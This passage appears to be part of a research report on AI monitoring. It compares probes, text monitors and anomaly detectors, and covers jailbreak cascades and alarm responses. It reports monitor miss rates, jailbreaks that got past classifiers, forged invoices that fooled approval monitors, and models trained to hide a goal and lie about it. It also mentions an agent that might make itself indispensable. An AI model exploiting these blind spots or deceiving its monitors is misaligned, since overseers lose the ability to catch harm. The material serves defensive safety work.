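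Labels therefore helped even with a new trigger. But the backdoors all produced one of the same two behaviours, a refusal or a negative opinion, so the test was only partly new. The researchers also report a false positive rate (about 12%) only for their own detector, so it is unclear whether the detectors' thresholds were equally strict.

The anomaly detector did worst on harmful requests in plain language, with an AUROC of 0.65 on Llama 3 8B. A supervised detector trained on such requests reached 0.99. On a larger Qwen model, the anomaly detector scored 0.94 and the supervised detector 0.98. The supervised detector had to run the model at least 65 times per prompt, while the anomaly detector slowed the model by less than 0.1%.

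In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds more carefully, using real users' harmless prompts. They tested two detectors on twelve families of jailbreak absent from the training data. One ranks a prompt's activations at each layer against those of known harmless and malicious prompts, then uses an isolation forest to find unusual patterns. The other is a linear probe trained on the same 1,600 prompts. The table gives average recall across the families.

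| Monitored model | Isolation forest, 1% limit on false alarms | Linear probe, 1% limit | Isolation forest, 5% limit | Linear probe, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13% | 36% | 57% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 42% | 74% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 29% | 61% | 51% |
| Vicuna 7B | 37% | 19% | 55% | 40% |

The isolation forest did better on three of the four models at the 5% limit, and the probe did better on three at the 1% limit. But the isolation forest is not a pure anomaly detector, because half of its 1,600 comparison prompts are labelled malicious. Its results also overstate its typical performance, because Tehabsim and colleagues used the published random settings, which ranked first or second among about 50 alternatives on every model.

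The choice of harmless prompts used to set the threshold also had a large effect. With a threshold set on curated instructions, the linear probe on Llama 2 would have caught 95% of the jailbreaks instead of 71%, but it would also have flagged about 20% of one set of real users' harmless prompts, four times the intended rate.

One detector in the study needs no labels and uses only text, flagging passages that a language model predicts poorly. At the 5% limit, it caught no more than 25% of the jailbreaks on average. But on three models, it caught every attack that added a strange string of characters to the request. The probe caught almost none of these attacks on two of those models.

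In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) report a much larger advantage for anomaly detection. They trained a text-based detector on about 40,000 safe prompts and compared it with specialised safety classifiers. When each method's threshold was set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in one dataset, the detector flagged 2.0% of safe prompts and the best safety classifier flagged 75.2%.

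The safe test prompts came from the same collections as the detector's training data, while the offensive posts came from elsewhere, so the detector could have succeeded by recognising the source. The anomaly detectors that researchers at ETH Zürich tested performed badly on harmless material from new sources. However, Ganguly and colleagues report 75% fewer false alarms than traditional methods on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, so the source may not fully explain the detector's success.

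Some detectors need labels for ordinary harmful requests but not for jailbreaks. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports average AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98 for one such detector on six unseen attacks against models that accept images. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a rival method did reasonably well on some attacks but much worse on others.

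None of these studies shows that a detector without labels beats a supervised monitor on new misbehaviour at a false positive rate acceptable to an operator. The quirky-model experiments are another reason for caution, because detectors that worked on one model failed on another.

### The three approaches side by side

A reviewer who receives an alarm also needs to know what caused it. A text monitor can explain its verdict in words, but only if the operator asks it to. Kimi K3 returned only a number for each chunk, so Reflection AI could not tell why the model had missed the harmful chunks. *GateWatch* (2026) points out that common probe designs combine many activation values in each decision, which makes probes harder to interpret.

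| | Text monitor | Probe | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels needed** | None for a prompted model, but someone must write the policy. Kimi K3's had 42 detailed criteria. | From tens of examples to the million chunks behind the Iris Cyber Probe. | None to build one. Min and colleagues used 200 harmless examples. |
| **Access needed** | The text of the activity. | The model's activations, live or from a replay, as Oldfield and colleagues showed. | Activations for some designs. The detector from Ganguly and colleagues needs only text. |
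| **Cost** | High. Kimi K3 does about 300,000 times as much arithmetic per new token as the Iris Cyber Probe. | Low. The Iris Cyber Probe cut output by 4.8% on shared processors. | From under 0.1% of the model's speed for Min and colleagues to 12 seconds or more per case for functional attribution. |
| **Explanation offered** | Reasons and quotations on request, though asking for them can raise false alarms, as in AutoMonitor-Bench. | A score for each token, which shows where the problem is but not why. | Usually only a distance from normal. Hodoscope, from Zhong and colleagues, picks out actions for a person to read. |
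| **Known failures** | Good when the harm is clear. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands but 19% of actions with ambiguous permissions. | Good when the training data matches. The Iris Cyber Probe caught 93% of harmful chunks, but the high-stakes probe caught 43% of cases at a 1% false positive rate. | Weaker than a probe in the ETH Zürich tests, with recall of 26% to 64% against 88% to 96%. |
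| **Unknown failures** | Unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled an act of cheating as routine until Zhong and colleagues described the trick. | Patchy. The linear probe tested by Tehabsim and colleagues caught 19% to 42% of unfamiliar jailbreaks at the 1% limit. | Possible but noisy. Hodoscope found an unknown benchmark flaw, while the combined monitor from Feng and colleagues flagged 98% of harmless Swahili conversations. |

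## Combining monitors and responding to an alarm

A developer who cannot afford to run a text monitor on all traffic can use a cascade, in which a probe scores every run and passes only the suspicious ones to the text monitor. If the company whose agents complete a million runs a month, 100 of them harmful, uses a probe with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the probe passes on 95 harmful runs and 49,995 harmless ones, or 50,090 in total. A text monitor that catches 90% of the harmful runs it receives and flags 1% of the harmless ones then raises about 86 real alarms and 500 false ones.

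| | Runs the text monitor reads | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor alone | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probe alone | 0 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Cascade | 50,090 | 86 | 500 | 15% |

The text monitor now reads 5% of the traffic, and one reviewer can check every alarm, spending ten minutes on each. Without the probe, the company needed 14 reviewers. With the probe, however, it misses four or five more harmful runs a month.

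The fall in false alarms depends on the text monitor still flagging only 1% of the harmless runs the probe selects. Those runs are likely to be the ones that most resemble misbehaviour, such as security work. If the text monitor flags 5% of them, it raises 2,500 false alarms and precision drops to 3%. In the worst case, the probe passes on all 9,999 runs that originally caused false alarms, so the cascade saves computation but no reviewer time. A developer should therefore measure the text monitor's false positive rate on the cases that reach it, because the rate on ordinary traffic may be much lower.

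The text monitor also cannot catch anything the probe misses. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend a first stage with high recall, even if its precision is low, followed by increasingly precise stages.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built for real traffic. Attackers had found ways past the original Constitutional Classifiers, partly because the output classifier checked replies without the requests needed to interpret them. The team replaced both old classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply in the context of the request as the model writes it. This increased the compute required by half, because a larger model now processed the replies.

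The team then reduced the cost in two steps. First, a smaller exchange classifier, about a third as expensive as the main one, read everything and passed on roughly 10% of exchanges. If the main classifier costs 1 per exchange, the average cost of this cascade is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small classifier accounts for 77% of that compute. The second step was to replace it with a linear probe on the monitored model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe uses almost no compute and forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, so average compute fell to about 0.055, an eighth of its previous level.

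The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the first exchange classifier. A newer main classifier and more efficient software reduced computation by a factor of about three, and the cascade accounts for most of the remaining reduction.

The main classifier does not simply overrule the probe. For exchanges that reach it, the system combines the two scores, before converting them to probabilities:

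final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.8.

The probe's training also differs from that of the original output classifier, which learned to predict harm from a reply's opening words. A dangerous recipe may begin with the same words as a harmless chemistry lesson. If every token of the recipe counted equally as harmful, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a probability of about one half. The team instead averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and gave high-scoring tokens the most weight. Low-scoring tokens then count for very little, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. The Iris Cyber Probe's designers later adapted this method.

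The table compares the four systems. A serious jailbreak is a strategy that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Relative compute | Serious jailbreaks found | Testers' queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
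| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the best supported of these results. The jailbreak counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce nearly four serious jailbreaks on average, but one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the rewards and half of the questions between tests.

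Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a strategy that answered all eight questions in that much detail. No participant in the bounty programme for the earlier cascade found one either, but experts outside the programme found such strategies against that cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The 0.05% refusal rate was measured in December 2025, when the final system scored real traffic without blocking any of it. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers, but their own rebuilt version of that design had a rate of only 0.073%. The cascade without the probe had a rate of 0.036%, so adding the probe did not reduce refusals.

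OpenAI also uses two stages for biological risks, but its first stage only checks whether the text is about biology. It therefore sends a biology student's homework to the second stage, whereas Anthropic's probe is meant to pick out harmful exchanges in the first stage.

### Whether monitors miss the same cases

A developer can also run two monitors side by side and flag a case if either one does. This raises recall, at the price of more false alarms, but only if the monitors miss different cases. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful runs. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the runs. If they miss exactly the same runs, both miss 10%, and the second monitor adds nothing. For two monitors with the same miss rate m, the general formula is

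missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses. With a miss rate of 10%, a correlation of 0.3 means that both miss 3.7%, and a correlation of 0.5 means that both miss 5.5%.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains why a lower correlation between monitors' errors does not always mean fewer shared errors. For example, if two monitors each miss 20% of harmful runs and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, 7.2% of harmful runs get past both. A more accurate but more correlated pair misses only 5.5%.

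To measure overlap, a developer can run both monitors on the same planted cases, at the thresholds planned for actual use, and count the cases that both miss. If each monitor misses 20 of 200 cases and their errors are independent, they would share about two misses. Eight shared misses would mean a correlation of about 0.33 between their errors.

In 2025, Shah and colleagues expected different kinds of monitor to have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes", but there was little measurement to support this. Cunningham and colleagues later compared monitors' scores on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. The probe's scores correlated less with the main classifier's scores than the small classifier's did, although all three had similar training data. Combining the probe with the main classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The team chose the weights for each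 pair on the test cases themselves, which biases the results upward, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and main classifier. The correlation is based on the ranking of all the exchanges, so it does not measure the share of attacks that both monitors miss.

Tests by Kramár and colleagues limit how large the share of cyberattacks missed by both monitors could be. Their rolling attention probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, so the share missed by both the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash was at most 2.4%. For attacks rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%, so the share missed by both could be anywhere from zero to 20.7%. It would be 8.8% if their errors were independent.

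*Telling FIBS* provides clearer evidence that a probe can catch what a text monitor cannot. Researchers at FAR.AI used two specially trained models that both denied having the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the written reasoning removed, nothing in the text distinguished the lie from the honest denial. A probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. Its training data came from a set of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained falsehoods, and a reader could identify most of these from the conversation. The study reports success in a setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective, but models trained to have a hidden goal may differ from one that develops its own.

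The same study tested agents with a secret side task. After each tool call, the agent was asked whether it had done anything the user did not ask for, and the probe compared the activations for "yes" and "no". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor that could not read the agent's reasoning. These figures are too close to suggest that either monitor could replace the other, and we cannot tell from them whether the two missed the same steps.

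A model's own refusals and a probe can also complement each other. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* replays recorded attacks on the model Beam, 8.27% of which had succeeded. Only 0.56% would have succeeded without triggering the Iris Cyber Probe, so the probe caught about 93% of the attacks that Beam's safeguards had missed. But an attacker needs only one success, and of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, 77 had at least one successful attack before monitoring and 16 still had one that the probe missed. The attacker also could not adapt to the probe in this test.

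### When monitors share the same evidence

Monitors can fail together because they rely on the same document. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested twelve small models that approved or blocked payments to suppliers. Each model checked the payment against one of three sources, such as the invoice or the company's record of the supplier. In the main experiment, attacks fooled only monitors that read the affected source into approving a fraud, but they could fool models from every family that read it. Three different models that read the same forged invoice therefore provide little more protection than one.

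Zanolini compared vote-counting rules with a rule that requires approval from monitors on at least two sources. The two-source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% and was no safer. No rule based on the twelve models alone could handle every attack tested, because one attack left only one source approving correct payments. Adding ordinary software that compared the payment details solved this for the measured attacks.

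A probe and a text monitor usually depend on the same conversation. If a forged invoice convinces the monitored model, its activations may show no intent to deceive, and the payment looks ordinary to the text monitor. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that the model computes its activations from its input, so an ideal monitor with all of that input would gain nothing from the activations. Real monitors fall short of this ideal, and a probe can make information easier to find. But Oldfield and colleagues measured small gains from the original activations, which is another reason not to assume that a probe's errors are independent of a text monitor's. For an important action, checking a separate record may add more protection than another monitor reading the same conversation.

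### Turning unfamiliar cases into labels

Risks that a developer overlooks become blind spots for a probe, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* warns, and for a text monitor too. The labelling process that Anthropic proposed for anomaly detectors could fill some of these gaps. For agent runs, it could work like this:

1. The detector ranks the month's runs by how far they depart from the reference data.
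2. People read as many of the highest-ranked runs as they have time for, and label each one harmful, harmless or unclear.
3. Harmful runs become training examples for the probe, and the developer adds a description of the behaviour to the text monitor's policy.
4. Harmless runs join the reference data and the probe's harmless examples.
5. The developer tests the revised monitors on separate cases and resets their thresholds.

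A detector that flags 1% of a million runs would produce 10,000 cases, so the cases need to be ranked for review. Reading the top 200 at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours. The cascade in the example misses about 14 harmful runs. If five of these use the same new trick and one reaches the top 200, a reviewer who recognises the trick can search the logs for the other four.

Even a few labels can improve a monitor, as the 20 Swahili conversations did for the one from Feng and colleagues. The developer can also write variations on a newly discovered case, although the probe might then learn features of the variations instead of the misbehaviour.

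Shah and colleagues suggest that anomaly detectors could also serve as a low-compute first stage in a cascade. That would reduce the total computation, but the detector would discard misbehaviour that looks ordinary before it reached any other monitor. Running the detector alongside the probe avoids this problem.

Labels from this process do not represent normal traffic, because the detector flagged the cases for being unusual. To estimate how common misbehaviour is, a developer also needs a random sample. Zhong and colleagues found with GPT-5.4-mini that more examples do not always help the text monitor.

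A developer could use the same labels to train the monitored model to behave better. Shah and colleagues see a possible virtuous cycle here but warn that a model trained against a monitor may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor cannot detect. They recommend using different techniques for training a model and for checking it afterwards.

### Matching the response to the precision

Shah and colleagues argue that costlier responses to an alarm require higher precision. They don't give numerical thresholds, but a developer can estimate one by comparing the cost of responding to a false alarm with the harm avoided when the alarm is real:

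break-even precision = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + harm avoided)

The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation. For suspension, the harm avoided includes only harm that an immediate shutdown would prevent but blocking the action and investigating would not.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm avoided if it is real | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
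| Log the case | $0.01 | $10 | 0.1% |
| Have a person audit it | $10 | $190 | 5% |
| Block the action | $20 | $180 | 10% |
| Suspend the model | $900,000 | $100,000 | 90% |

With these costs, the probe alone is precise enough to justify logging, and its alarms are also useful for deciding what the text monitor reads. The cascade's 15% precision justifies auditing and blocking but is far too low to justify suspension. This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' view that even an extremely confident alarm should usually lead to an audit first, except in deployments where speed is critical.

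**Logging** requires few resources and gives investigators a record of what happened before and after an alarm. However, it cannot prevent the first harmful action, and the record is useful only if someone reads it.

A human audit can be a ten-minute review of one run or a long investigation into whether the model is misaligned. Shah and colleagues mean the long investigation when they say that auditing requires high precision. A developer can use the short review to decide which cases to investigate at length.

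Blocking an action disrupts the agent's work less when the agent can try something safer, as in Claude Code's auto mode, and is more valuable when the action is irreversible. A developer might therefore set a lower threshold for blocking the deletion of a database than for blocking an edit to a draft. Milder options than refusal include adding an instruction to the prompt, rewriting the reply without the harmful content, and passing the request to a weaker model. The system can also ask the monitored model for several alternative actions and run the least suspicious one. If all the alternatives look suspicious, the case for an audit is stronger.

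An alarm from the Iris Cyber Probe is meant to steer the model towards a safe answer. The reply can then continue, provided the probe stops flagging harm once the model declines.

Suspending the model affects everyone who uses it, so the developer needs better evidence than an average alarm provides. The highest-scoring alarms may be much more precise than the rest, but if reviewers have confirmed 18 of the top 20, the true precision could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. While a person investigates, the developer can pause only the agent involved and keep the model running for other customers.

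A monitor can be accurate and still lead to a harmful response. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* cites research in which a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 could make an agent less successful once it was allowed to intervene. The paper distinguishes evidence that activations contain a useful signal from evidence that an alarm based on them is ready for use, and none of its four tests met the standard for an alarm that is ready for use.

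Blocking an AI system's actions is not always safe either. Shah and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car heading for a wall, where blocking the driving system leaves the car without a driver. An agent managing a power grid or a company's finances might be equally difficult to stop safely. The developer could hand control to a simpler, more trusted system, but that system may be unable to manage a situation the more capable agent has created. A misaligned agent could also make itself indispensable on purpose. Shah and colleagues suggest periodic drills in which the fallback system takes over.
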